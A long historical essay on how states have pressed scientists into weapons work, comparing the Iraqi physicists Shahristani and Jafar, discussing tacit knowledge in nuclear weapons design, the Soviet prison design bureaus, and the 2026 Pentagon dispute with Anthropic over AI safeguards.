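# Coercion of technical experts into weapons work, and refusal by insiders under state pressure

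## How states press experts to work on weapons, and what refusal means

Weapons programmes depend on scientists and engineers, and over the past century several governments have used prison, threats, bribes or legal orders to try to make them do work they did not want to do. In Iraq, the nuclear chemist Hussain al-Shahristani endured 11 years of prison and torture because he refused to help Saddam Hussein's government develop an atomic bomb, as Kobayashi recounts in *Interview with Hussain Al-Shahristani* (2024). In the Soviet Union, from 1930 into the 1950s, the secret police ran prison design bureaus (*sharashkas*) in which imprisoned specialists did research and engineering for the state. In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude, an ultimatum with a Friday deadline to loosen its safeguards against autonomous weapons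 and domestic surveillance, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions*.

Shahristani could have been killed for his answer, while an engineer at Anthropic could resign. But in all three cases, officials wanted something only certain people could supply.

### Why a state needs particular people

A government can seize a laboratory and all its documents and still be unable to build what the laboratory was building, partly because it lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners cannot fully write down. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces the idea to Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in Britain who feared that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had endangered the freedom of science. Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell" and argued from this that no state could take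 possession of such personal knowledge, so scientists should govern their own work.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent them rather than copy them.

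Their evidence, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins with how badly physicists in 1942 underestimated the work of building a bomb. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of bomb design. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once someone had made the plutonium. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had about 3,000 technical staff. Many were working on practical problems the physicists had barely considered, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles and making detonators all round a sphere fire almost simultaneously.

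MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapons designers. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a design would behave, but they still did not trust the programs alone. They considered a prediction pretty good if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, and one interviewee estimated that the country had about fifty good designers. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on designing weapons and failed, saying the subject was "too dynamic."

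The spread of the bomb to other countries comes closer to a test of the argument. If later teams had lacked only information, good drawings should have let them go much faster than the wartime American Manhattan Project. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for Moscow from inside Los Alamos, yet took slightly longer than the Americans had. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, asked for 70 people for the first Soviet weapons laboratory. Officials questioned why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The British had Fuchs and some twenty other Los Alamos veterans, and took five years.

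| Programme | Start | First test | Close contact with an earlier team | Began by copying an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

These dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because each programme also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, and nobody knows how fast the designers would have gone with the material already available. Livermore, America's second weapons laboratory, is a better comparison because it opened in 1952 with access to the national stock of material and to Los Alamos's documents. Its first two tests were embarrassing failures, but it had deliberately chosen an untried kind of core, so inexperience may not fully explain them. The interviewees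 also had a motive for saying that weapons design can only be learned through experience, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the claim supports continued testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi raised this objection themselves and answered that the laboratories' computer specialists, who had every reason to play up their programs, did not claim that programs were enough.

A more serious objection is that the latecomers succeeded. The first tests overseas all seem to have worked, and apart from Britain, none of the countries in the table had extensive contact with people who had built a bomb before. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore once asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they did. But a paper design leaves out the casting, machining and wiring that took up so much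 of the effort at Los Alamos. Dennis still seems about right that lacking tacit knowledge was a "show slower" and not a show stopper, since later states reinvented what they could not import.

One person's refusal will rarely make a weapon impossible. It may delay a programme by years if few others have the skill, but hardly at all once anyone can buy equipment that does the same work. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only in the "golden hands" of one technician per laboratory and is now done by a machine. Buying equipment has not always been enough, however. In the 1980s Iraq bought vacuum furnaces, specialised presses and high-speed cameras from Western firms, but a shortage of skilled people still held back its uranium separation and weapon design.

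### Forms of pressure

Coercion is getting someone to work by harming them or their family, or threatening to. For example, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took charge of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, he threatened to imprison anyone he found deliberately delaying the work, as Braut-Hegghammer describes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016).

Inducement means getting someone to work by offering something they want, such as money, rank, better prison conditions or release. Lenin gave the specialists he inherited from the old regime good pay and privileges, although he knew most of them disapproved of his government. His reason, quoted in the New Statesman (2016), was that "without them we cannot build communism."

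Legal compulsion is an order backed by statute that a firm or person must supply goods, services or labour. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to issue such an order to Anthropic, and a Defense Department official spoke of forcing the company to adapt its model "without any safeguards", according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic*. The order would have bound the company, but whether it could bind an individual engineer is a separate legal question. Hegseth also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk instead, which doesn't compel anyone to work but loses the company customers. The Pentagon applied the label, and an appeals court upheld it in September 2026, according to Federal Times's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

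An exit ban stops a person from leaving a country, either through an order or by confiscating their passport. Soviet officials imposed one on the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa in 1934, when he came home on a visit from Cambridge. A ban doesn't by itself make anyone work, but it closes off emigration, which is often the least dangerous way to refuse.

In practice officials mix these methods. The Soviet prison bureaus combined coercion and inducement, because extra food means far more to a man when the authority offering it has also locked him up and kept him hungry.

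### Forms of response

Open refusal means telling those in charge that one will not do the work, as Shahristani did. Withdrawal means leaving a project or post to avoid doing the work, whatever reason one gives. The physicist Joseph Rotblat withdrew from Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. Disclosure means telling a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public about the work, as the technician Mordechai Vanunu did in 1986 when he gave the *Sunday Times* his photographs of Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona. Disclosure is separate from refusal, since a person can disclose the work and keep doing it, or refuse it without telling outsiders.

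Minimal compliance is accepting the task but doing as little as possible, slowly or badly, without saying so. Libya's nuclear scientists look like an example, since according to Braut-Hegghammer they often did not show up for work. Perhaps they objected to the bomb, or perhaps they were just bored because neither the telephones nor the laboratory equipment worked. The regime could not simply dismiss them, because Libya had too few scientists. The Egyptians it hired to fill the gaps went on strike in 1977, during a conflict between Egypt and Libya, and apparently negotiated better conditions.

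When a state presses a company, the company and its staff may respond differently. Employees elsewhere in Silicon Valley publicly lobbied against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, while company executives pursued the military business Anthropic had lost, according to BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push*.

### Telling "cannot" from "will not"

A ruler who orders a bomb and is told that it needs three more years usually has no way to check. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which the agent doing the work knows more about it than the principal who ordered it and may want something else. Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on archives and fieldwork, found that neither Saddam nor Muammar Gaddafi knew anything about nuclear science and that their scientists passed on only selective information. In 1985 Iraq's leading scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough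 by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they could see that they would miss the date, but nobody was willing to tell him. Libya's authorities at one point believed that they were five years from a bomb, according to a seminar report by the VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna. Libyan scientists had spent the whole of the 1980s trying to produce centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, without producing any.

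A ruler can learn little from failure, because honest weapons work fails so often. Livermore's designers were willing and well equipped, but their first devices fizzled. A nuclear test settles whether a device works, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, but it leaves much room for argument about why one failed. A saboteur and an unlucky colleague could produce the same result. This may be why Kamel never carried out his threat to jail people for deliberate delay, since he would have had to work out which delays were deliberate.

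The same ignorance makes a ruler vulnerable to experts who promise too much. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) describes how Juan Perón put the Austrian physicist Ronald Richter in charge of Argentina's nuclear programme after the Second World War. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, and he learned that the claim was false only after it was ridiculed abroad.

Rulers have tried to get around the problem with rival experts, deadlines and hostages. Kamel pitted Iraqi scientists against one another and made them repeat work that others had finished. A rival team can in principle expose a false excuse, but it takes up scarce experts and has its own reasons to lie. Iraq's scientists spent whole days in meetings blaming each other for delays. Kamel's deadlines also failed. In 1987 he asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine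 would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The expensive rotor cracked on its first test run, by Hymans's account, and Kamel still did not know what his engineers could do.

Holding an expert's relatives within reach makes the consequences of being caught disobeying worse, but it doesn't help the ruler see what happens in the laboratory. The UN Security Council had this threat to relatives in mind in 2002, when Resolution 1441 allowed weapons inspectors to take Iraqi scientists abroad for interviews together with their families.

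Hymans thinks managing by fear is self-defeating. All seven states that launched dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 got the bomb, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, three had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those three took about 17 years. He blames mainly the authoritarian management of the later programmes, which in his view deprived scientists of their professionalism and left them cynical and divided. Ten countries is a small sample, and export controls changed over the same period, though he replies that they became formidable only in the 1990s, some twenty years after the slowdown began. A review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) accepted that he had illustrated the value of good management, and noted that his book aims at a far more ambitious theory.

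Stalin's programme is a difficult case for Hymans because few states have been more coercive, yet it produced a bomb in only four years. Following the historian David Holloway, he answers that Soviet physicists kept their professional autonomy inside the system that the police state built around them. On Iraq, Hymans holds that the programme had crumbled from within by 1991, whereas Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. If she is right, the war prevented an Iraqi bomb that bad management had only delayed.

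### Who left the record

Only Obeidi can have known that he privately expected to need two years. Much of the evidence on coerced experts likewise comes from the people concerned, usually long afterwards and often when they had a reputation to defend.

*Iraq's chamber of horrors* (Fisk, 2021), for example, republished an account of a 1997 meeting at which Shahristani described protesting when Saddam walked into the Atomic Energy Organisation in 1979 and ordered work on nuclear weapons. Shahristani later became Iraq's oil minister and then president of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists against nuclear weapons, where his refusal is part of his standing. The 18-year gap and his later career are reasons to want a second witness to what he said in 1979, but not to doubt that he was imprisoned.

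Witnesses are also less reliable on matters further from what they saw themselves. In February 2003 Shahristani said, correctly, that Saddam had no nuclear arms, but he also said that Saddam was hiding thousands of tons of ingredients for chemical and biological weapons, as Bondoc reported in *Iraqi dissident* (2003). Iraqi records later suggested that the government was worried inspectors would find residue from a programme that had ended long before, according to War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*. Other exiles had claimed that Iraq successfully tested a nuclear device in 1989. Khidhir Hamza, a defector from the nuclear programme who had written a memoir about it, dismissed that claim when Pipes asked him about it in 2001.

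Minimal compliance is the hardest response to verify, because once a regime has fallen, an engineer who failed it has good reason to say that he failed on purpose. Historians have argued since 1945 over whether Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues held back from building Hitler an atomic bomb or did not know how. Readers' biases also make such cases harder to judge. Siddiqi (2014), in *Stalin's scientists*, complained that Western views of Soviet science suffer from "a simplistic dichotomy of good versus evil", which does not fit people who refused one task and accepted the next.

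The well-documented refusers are mostly people the state let live, so their cases probably make refusal look safer than it was. If the secret police shot an engineer for refusing, the only surviving record may be a file with a charge the interrogator chose and nothing in the engineer's own words.

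## Iraq, 1979–1991: one detained scientist refused and another agreed

In 1980 Barzan al-Tikriti, Saddam Hussein's half-brother and the head of Iraq's Mukhabarat intelligence service, asked two imprisoned scientists to build an atomic bomb. Hussain al-Shahristani refused and went back to prison, while Jafar Dhia Jafar agreed and went on to run the programme. They make an unusually good comparison because they were friends of the same age from Shia families, had foreign doctorates and foreign wives, and held senior posts at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Center outside Baghdad.

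Both scientists also survived, and most of the evidence comes from their own accounts. In *The Achilles Trap*, Coll (2024) compared their recollections with captured Iraqi files and found that Jafar's memory of his talk with Barzan fits what Barzan later wrote to Saddam.

### Two arrests

By late 1979 Shahristani had reason to expect trouble. Ayatollah Khomeini had come to power in Iran that year and was predicting Saddam's fall, and the Dawa Party, an underground Iraqi Shia movement, was planning to assassinate leaders of Saddam's Baath Party. Shahristani did not belong to Dawa, but he was devout, had once met Khomeini and knew some Shia activists. He had told his Canadian wife, Bernice, to be ready to leave Iraq at any time.

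On 4 December a security captain came to Tuwaitha and asked Shahristani to step outside. Officers of the Amn, a secret police force, then hung him from a hook in the ceiling, beat him with cables and gave him electric shocks. By his own count, this went on for 22 days. They wanted him to confess to working for Dawa and to denounce Jafar. That April, Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, had blown up parts of two reactors in a French warehouse where they were awaiting shipment to Tuwaitha. The interrogators suspected Jafar, whose father had been a minister under the old monarchy. They offered to release Shahristani if he would name Jafar as a traitor, but he refused. A Baath Party court sentenced him to life with hard labour after a hearing in which his own appointed lawyer called the defendants traitors.

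Jafar meanwhile wrote to Saddam, vouching for his friend and warning that locking him up would damage Iraq's nuclear ambitions. He got no answer. Before Christmas he sent his two teenage sons to a boarding school in England, where his wife already was, and then wrote again. On 16 January 1980 the Mukhabarat arrested him too. He spent two months in a windowless cell with four other men. Nobody beat or questioned him, though at night he could hear prisoners wailing in the interrogation rooms. In March his guards moved him to a larger cell of his own and started bringing him restaurant kebabs. On the table he found paper, a pen and a note saying he could write to anyone he liked.

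### Barzan's request

In June 1980 the prison's director took Jafar to see Barzan, who asked whether anyone had abused him. Barzan then told Jafar that the president wanted him to work towards a nuclear weapon. Jafar said that he was a physicist with no experience in the field. "We know you can do it," Barzan replied. Jafar recalls saying little else, but he decided to cooperate.

A few days later guards took Jafar to a large house with a garden by the Tigris, where he had a telephone, two televisions and five men watching him day and night. An intelligence officer brought him books from the library at Tuwaitha. He first picked a 1951 volume on large-scale separation of uranium isotopes, which summarised theoretical work from a laboratory with ties to the Manhattan Project. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope U-235, and a bomb needs uranium that is nearly all U-235, so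 separating it is one of the hardest parts of building one. Jafar read and did calculations for a year.

Around the same time, guards moved Shahristani from Abu Ghraib prison to a house in Mansour, a wealthy part of Baghdad, and gave him a cook. The torture had left him numb, and he was lying on the bedroom floor when Barzan came to see him. Barzan cursed the security men who had arrested him and said Saddam was very upset about the arrest. He then said Iraq needed a nuclear weapon, which would give it "a long arm to reshape the map of the Middle East."

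Like Jafar, Shahristani began by saying that he knew nothing about making atomic bombs, and Barzan dismissed this in almost the same words he had used with Jafar. Barzan can't have known whether either man was telling the truth, because outsiders can't easily check what an expert can do, but neither man escaped his demand by claiming incompetence. Barzan then told Shahristani that anyone unwilling to serve his country "does not deserve to be alive." Shahristani agreed that people have a duty to serve their country, but added that "what you are asking may not be a service to my country." This was a polite but open refusal, and he never changed his position.

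| | Shahristani | Jafar |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 4 December 1979, by the Amn | 16 January 1980, by the Mukhabarat |
| First weeks | 22 days of torture | A shared cell, no questions |
| Barzan's first request | Mid-1980, after the move to a house | June 1980, days before the move to a house |
| First answer | Refused | Decided to cooperate |
| After the Israeli strike of June 1981 | Refused again | Agreed to go back to work |
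| End of detention | Escaped, February 1991 | September 1981 |

### How the pressure worked

Both men went from bad conditions to comfortable ones. In Shahristani's case, the Amn probably tortured him for its own reasons, and Barzan probably saw a use, some months later, for a prisoner who now had a great deal to gain from saying yes. The Irish Times' *Two survivors who witnessed Saddam's brutality* gives some evidence for a single plan instead. According to that interview, Shahristani's torturers avoided leaving permanent marks because they hoped he would return to the nuclear programme. If so, some officials had his future work in mind within weeks of his arrest. But this looks like Shahristani's own guess about their motives, and he remembers them asking about Dawa and the sabotage in France. Different services also held him at different stages.

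Jafar's treatment looks more deliberate. The Mukhabarat, Barzan's own service, held Jafar for five months without questioning him, improved his conditions in stages, and then made the request. But it may also be that nobody had decided what to do with him.

Neither man knew when he would be released. Barzan occasionally visited Jafar during the year by the Tigris, and Jafar told him that he was doing the work, but Barzan never said what would be enough or when Jafar would be freed. This uncertainty probably put more pressure on Jafar than a fixed bargain, under which he could have done what was agreed and demanded his release. Instead, he could only keep showing that he was useful.

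Officials also told both men that they had been detained for their own protection. In the summer of 1981 Barzan told Shahristani that the Israelis would have got him if he had been outside, and Saddam later told Jafar that he had been concerned for his safety. These claims had some basis. Mossad agents beat Yahya al-Mashad, an Egyptian working for the Iraqi programme, to death in a Paris hotel room in June 1980, and two Iraqi nuclear scientists later died mysteriously in Europe. But by June 1980 Shahristani had been in custody for six months and Jafar for five, so these deaths cannot explain the arrests.

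Shahristani, who had been tortured, refused because what he had seen in the torture rooms convinced him that Saddam would use any weapon against Iraqis before he used it against anyone else. Jafar had heard people being tortured but had not gone through it himself, and he came to think of the bomb as a defence against Israel. The Amn's treatment of Shahristani may therefore have prevented Barzan from recruiting his second physicist.

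The threat to relatives doesn't predict their answers either. Jafar's wife and sons were in England when the Mukhabarat arrested him. Shahristani refused even though his wife, Bernice, and their son and daughter were in Baghdad with armed intelligence men living in their house, according to Fisk. He wanted them to leave the country and told The Irish Times that it would have been much easier for him if they had, but Bernice said she would not go while he was alive.

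### After the strike

On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets bombed Tuwaitha and destroyed the larger of the two French reactors, known as Osirak, before it was fueled. That summer Barzan visited both scientists again. He asked Shahristani whether the reactor could be repaired, and a few days later his deputy brought photographs of the damage. Shahristani looked at them but still would not work on a bomb. Barzan eventually gave up, and guards took Shahristani back to Abu Ghraib.

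Jafar was furious about the strike, which he later said had "destroyed all my scientific hopes and aspirations". He promised himself he would help create a new nuclear programme, and let Barzan know he was willing to go back to work. In September Barzan took him to the Republican Palace, where Saddam spoke bitterly about the strike and told him Iraq must have a nuclear weapon as a deterrent. Saddam then instructed Barzan to give Jafar everything he asked for. Jafar said he would try his best.

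### What refusal cost Shahristani

In Coll's chronology, Shahristani had already been sentenced to life in prison before Barzan asked him for anything. This conflicts with the usual short account, in which Saddam jailed him for refusing to build the bomb. Wilson Center's *Hussain Al-Shahristani*, a biographical note, gives that refusal as the reason for his whole imprisonment from 1979 to 1991, and Kobayashi's interview gives much the same account.

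Shahristani's own account in the 1990s is closer to Coll's than to the short version. He told Fisk that he had protested to Saddam, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but did not say that this led to his arrest. He said he had also complained to colleagues about the arrests and executions of Shia Muslims, and had thought himself too important to the nuclear programme for anyone to touch him. Then, by his account, a building contractor whom the police had tortured told them that Shahristani took part in religious activities at the mosque, which the police regarded as activity against the government. His complaints, and perhaps his objection to the bomb, may have made the police readier to act on this. The Irish Times reports the same objection, but its interview shares whole sentences with Fisk's, so the two are better treated as a single account.

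What the refusal cost him, then, was the chance of getting out in 1981. He spent another nine and a half years in Abu Ghraib, nearly all of it in solitary confinement on a concrete floor. Bernice brought the children to see him once a month. The prison carried out executions on Sundays and Wednesdays, and one day their son, seeing coffins queuing on the roofs of cars, asked whether one of them was for his father. (Coll says that prisoners in Shahristani's section were allowed no visitors. The rules may have changed, since Bernice says she first saw him 39 days after his arrest.)

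Barzan never acted on his threat, and none of the accounts explains why. The regime may have kept Shahristani alive in case it needed him later. He escaped on 14 February 1991, during the American and British air raids, when the security forces were in disarray. Fisk writes that he drove out in a security police car, wearing a police uniform, with the help of a fellow Shia prisoner, though The Irish Times says the helper was a guard. The family reached Iran through the Kurdish north.

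### How free was Jafar's choice?

The accounts of Jafar's imprisonment conflict more seriously, though he was probably not tortured. The defector Khidhir Hamza said that Jafar turned to weapons work only after torture and 20 months in prison, as Times Higher Education reported. Jafar says that nobody beat him. He also told Barzan in June 1980 that he had not been mistreated, which is weak evidence because Barzan was his jailer. But he has continued to deny it since Saddam's fall, when a claim of torture would have helped excuse ten years of work on the bomb. Hamza is also a poor witness. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, notes that Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel called Hamza a "professional liar" and that David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, concluded that he had started to exaggerate. Hamza's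 defenders included a former CIA director.

The reason for Jafar's imprisonment is unclear. Reiter says Iraq had held him since 1979 on suspicion of collaborating with the opposition. Coll says he was free until January 1980 and that his letters to Saddam were very likely the cause. Coll's dates are much more detailed and easier to believe. Their explanations of the cause are fairly close, since Coll also reports that the secret police were already accusing Jafar of treason in December 1979, before his letters had annoyed anyone.

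Jafar says the Israeli strike was decisive in his agreement. Lewis (2005), in *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes Memoir*, reports that Jafar's Norwegian-language book *Oppdraget* ("The Assignment") dates Iraq's pursuit of nuclear weapons from the bombing of Tuwaitha. Imad Khadduri, another scientist there, also says the weapons programme began only after the attack. Neither is a neutral witness, because this date makes their work a response to aggression rather than a breach of a treaty that Iraq had signed.

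The date is also hard to reconcile with Jafar's story. By his account, Barzan asked him for a nuclear weapon in June 1980, a year before the strike, and he decided then to cooperate. Shahristani remembers being asked for one at about the same time, and Hamza's memoir has Saddam ordering his scientists to build a bomb as early as December 1979. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded from new Iraqi sources that the strike triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. All of this can be true if Saddam wanted a bomb by 1980 but had only one physicist working on it, reading library books under guard, until an organised effort began in late 1981.

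Jafar was coerced before he agreed. The Mukhabarat had held him for five months without charge, he knew his friend had been punished for much less than defying the president, and he made his decision in the office of the man who controlled his release. He may not have felt free to refuse Saddam even before that. In 1974, when he was working at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, an Iraqi diplomat brought him a message from Saddam asking him to come home, and he took it as a request he could not refuse.

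Still, the strike seems to have changed Jafar's attitude. Colleagues who had never been in prison were just as angry. One who was training in France compared the bombing to having a child murdered, and Khadduri recalled that "our vengeance was way up." There is therefore no need to assume that Jafar was faking his anger to please his captors. Reiter also quotes him persuading Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that leaving would prove Iraq's intentions and that it was better to "stay inside and learn how to deceive them." It is harder to see how Barzan could have forced Jafar to volunteer this advice than to do calculations.

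The most plausible reading is that prison made Jafar comply and the strike then made him committed to the work. Nobody can say whether anger alone would have persuaded him, because he was still under guard when he offered to go back. He also could not easily have changed his mind later. According to the extract from Hamza's memoir on Simon & Schuster's site, Iraq let no senior official emigrate in the decade before 1994 and kept blacklists at its borders.

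### What the programme achieved

According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew after the attack from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Times Higher Education also gives 7,000 people, working under the codename Petrochemical 3, but puts the budget at just over $7 billion. Reiter took his figures from Hamza and from Jafar's book, so they are best treated as rough.

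The programme stayed secret for some time. Nearly two years after Jafar met Saddam, the CIA's assessment *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) found no identifiable weapons programme. The agency's analysts expected Iraq to need a foreign-supplied reactor to make plutonium, and thought that without much more foreign help Iraq could not produce material for a weapon before the 1990s. But Jafar's teams were working on enriching uranium, which does not need a reactor.

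Enrichment went slowly. The Iraqis tried several methods at once and later concentrated on gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate out the lighter U-235. West German firms supplied important parts of the technology. Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* points out that Hussein Kamel broke Saddam's firm rule against seeking sensitive help from abroad. By August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait, it had one working centrifuge, equipment for making more and plans for 1,000. Part of this account comes from the memoir of Obeidi, the centrifuge chief. The CIA's review of the book, *The Bomb in My Garden*, says that American nuclear specialists found his story largely accurate.

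How close Iraq was to a bomb depends on which obstacle one considers. Jafar estimated in 1990 that by 1993 or 1994 the centrifuges would be ready and would have produced enough uranium for one bomb. Albright estimated enough for two by 1995. After the invasion, Iraq also started a crash programme to use its existing reactor fuel: 12 kilograms of French uranium enriched to 93 per cent and about 14 kilograms enriched to 80 per cent. It planned to enrich this fuel further with some 50 centrifuges. Some UN inspectors thought the programme could have produced a device by mid-1991. Reiter doubts it, because Iraq had not yet built the centrifuges or made the uranium gas to feed them. Iraq also had not finished the explosive lenses that squeeze the core or the device that starts the chain reaction. Science wrote after interviewing Jafar in exile that he "never managed to make a bomb."

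Reiter doubts that Iraq could have had a bomb in time for the Gulf War. This is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's view that, until it invaded Kuwait, Iraq was on course to have one by the mid-1990s.

### What one refusal changed

Shahristani's refusal doesn't seem to have slowed the programme much. None of these accounts attributes any of the delays to his absence. Saddam needed someone to lead the effort, and Jafar was the obvious choice whether or not Shahristani joined him.

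The Israeli strike also made Shahristani's knowledge less valuable to the regime. He had run the nuclear chemistry department at the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, and nuclear chemists extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. That skill was useful in 1980, when Iraq was expecting two French reactors. After June 1981 the work shifted to enriching uranium. One of the methods Iraq pursued, electromagnetic separation, uses magnets to bend beams of uranium ions so that the lighter ions land in a different place. Jafar, an accelerator physicist, had spent his career on similar work.

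Even if Shahristani had agreed in 1980, he might not have been able to do much. Reiter argues that Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium. Iraq estimated in 1979 that it could produce about two kilograms a year, and even the most sophisticated bomb needs around five. Diverting enough for a single weapon would have taken some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, in view of French technicians. Shahristani would perhaps have been most useful on a secret plutonium reactor that Iraq began planning in 1985. Iraq abandoned it in 1988 without getting beyond theoretical studies, apparently because other projects, above all electromagnetic separation, were taking the resources. Another good nuclear chemist might have saved the reactor, but the designers had not worked out how to make the heavy water it would need, and chemistry was not the reason Iraq abandoned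 it.

Saddam also had many other scientists, and could recruit most of them without imprisoning them. In May 1981 he gave cars to about twenty of the top people at Tuwaitha, and scientists in the nuclear programme did not have to fight in the war with Iran. Hamza, who by his own account rose to direct the weapons programme, had a high salary, foreign travel and a house in Saddam's compound. "I had sold out for a Mercedes," he wrote in his memoir, as quoted in Middle East Quarterly's review. Khadduri says that Hamza did little weapons work, so Hamza's rank is in doubt, but the inducements Hamza describes fit Coll's report of the cars.

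The secret police may have delayed the bomb more by arresting Shahristani and Jafar than Shahristani did by refusing to work on it. The arrests removed two of Tuwaitha's most senior scientists just as Saddam was deciding that he wanted a weapon. Jafar returned to work 20 months later, but Shahristani never did. Jafar had warned Saddam of such a disruption in his first letter.

Shahristani's other refusal, made under torture in December 1979, may have mattered more to the programme. The Amn offered to free him if he named Jafar as a traitor, at a time when the regime was executing people for treason. If he had agreed, Iraq might well have lost the physicist who later led its bomb programme.

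## Prison laboratories in the Soviet Union and at Buchenwald

In 1980 Saddam Hussein's intelligence chief tried to make two prisoners design a bomb. The Soviet secret police had routinely forced prisoners to do design work in its prison design bureaus between 1929 and 1953.

The practice grew out of a campaign against educated specialists. In the Shakhty case of 1928, a court convicted dozens of engineers and technicians of "wrecking", the Soviet term for deliberate industrial sabotage. Stalin said the next year that such people were in every branch of industry, and the police began searching for them. In *Неизвестные страницы судеб ученых особых конструкторских бюро*, a study of imprisoned weapons designers in the Urals city of Perm, Shevyrin counts 1,152 engineers convicted of wrecking in 1931 alone. Many of them felled timber or dug canals in the camps. Factories soon ran short of engineers,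 and senior officials began to take an interest in those they had imprisoned.

By December 1929 the police had gathered arrested aircraft designers in Moscow's Butyrka prison and put them to work on new planes. Nikolai Polikarpov and Dmitry Grigorovich designed the I-5 fighter there and went free in 1931. A secret circular of 15 May 1930 extended the method to other industries. Officials were to employ people convicted of "wrecking" (sabotage) mainly on secret police premises and help them with their experiments. Bureaus followed in Moscow, Leningrad, Taganrog, Rostov and Kazan.

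Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki* says instead that scientists awaiting sentence in 1937 proposed the arrangement themselves and that the police official Lavrenty Beria accepted. Some prisoners may well have offered projects in the hope of avoiding Siberia, but the circular shows that the system was already seven years old by then.

In July 1931 the Soviet secret police took over a convent in Suzdal. The following year they opened a laboratory there, where about 19 leading specialists in plague and tularaemia had to develop biological weapons. It ran until 1936, when the scientists moved to an army facility on an island in Lake Seliger.

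In 1938 Beria centralized the system under a new department of special design bureaus inside the secret police. It became the Special Technical Bureau in 1939 and the Fourth Special Department in 1941. A ministry order of November 1949 added civilian research to its work. The department closed in 1953, the year Stalin died.

| Facility | Period | Specialists | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzdal convent | 1932–1936 | About 19 | Biological weapons |
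| Tupolev's group, Moscow | From 1939 | 150 | Bombers |
| Bureau 172, Leningrad, moved to Perm in the war | From about 1938 | 150 | Artillery |
| Bureau at Plant 98, Perm | From 1941 | 20 | Propellant |
| Bureau 40, Kazan | 1941 to about 1948 | About 20, plus some 20 free employees | Propellant |

Nobody has a reliable total for the number of specialists who passed through the prison bureaus. In their history of the Kazan bureau, *Особое техническое бюро № 40*, Nuriev and Usmanova (2021) think there were hundreds or even thousands. Many personnel files are still secret, and only 50 or 60 prisoners left memoirs. Even the higher figure would be small compared with the nearly 3.8 million people convicted of counter-revolutionary crimes between 1921 and early 1954.

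### Did the police arrest people in order to employ them?

The historian Asif Siddiqi argues that the Soviet secret police sometimes arrested experts for their skills. According to David-Fox's summary of his argument in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (2016), the secret police believed that forced labour cost almost nothing, so they targeted professions they could use. For example, they "recruited" geologists by arresting them and sending them to work in mining.

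The weapons designers' files suggest that recruitment was less deliberate. Mikhail Tsirulnikov inspected artillery for the army before his arrest. Interrogators accused him of accepting defective weapons, and according to his son their beatings left him blind in one eye. In February 1939 a military lawyer concluded that the case for sabotage was unproven, and a second investigation reported that there were no records of defective deliveries. A secret police board sentenced him to eight years anyway, and he became the leading designer at Bureau 172. Lev Kallistov, an artillery colonel who ended up in the same bureau, came out of interrogation with a broken hand and broken ribs. Interrogators trying to recruit designers would be unlikely to injure their eyes and hands. Georgy Zhukov, who had run the technical side of an oxygen plant, spent two years in ordinary camps before his transfer to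 a bureau.

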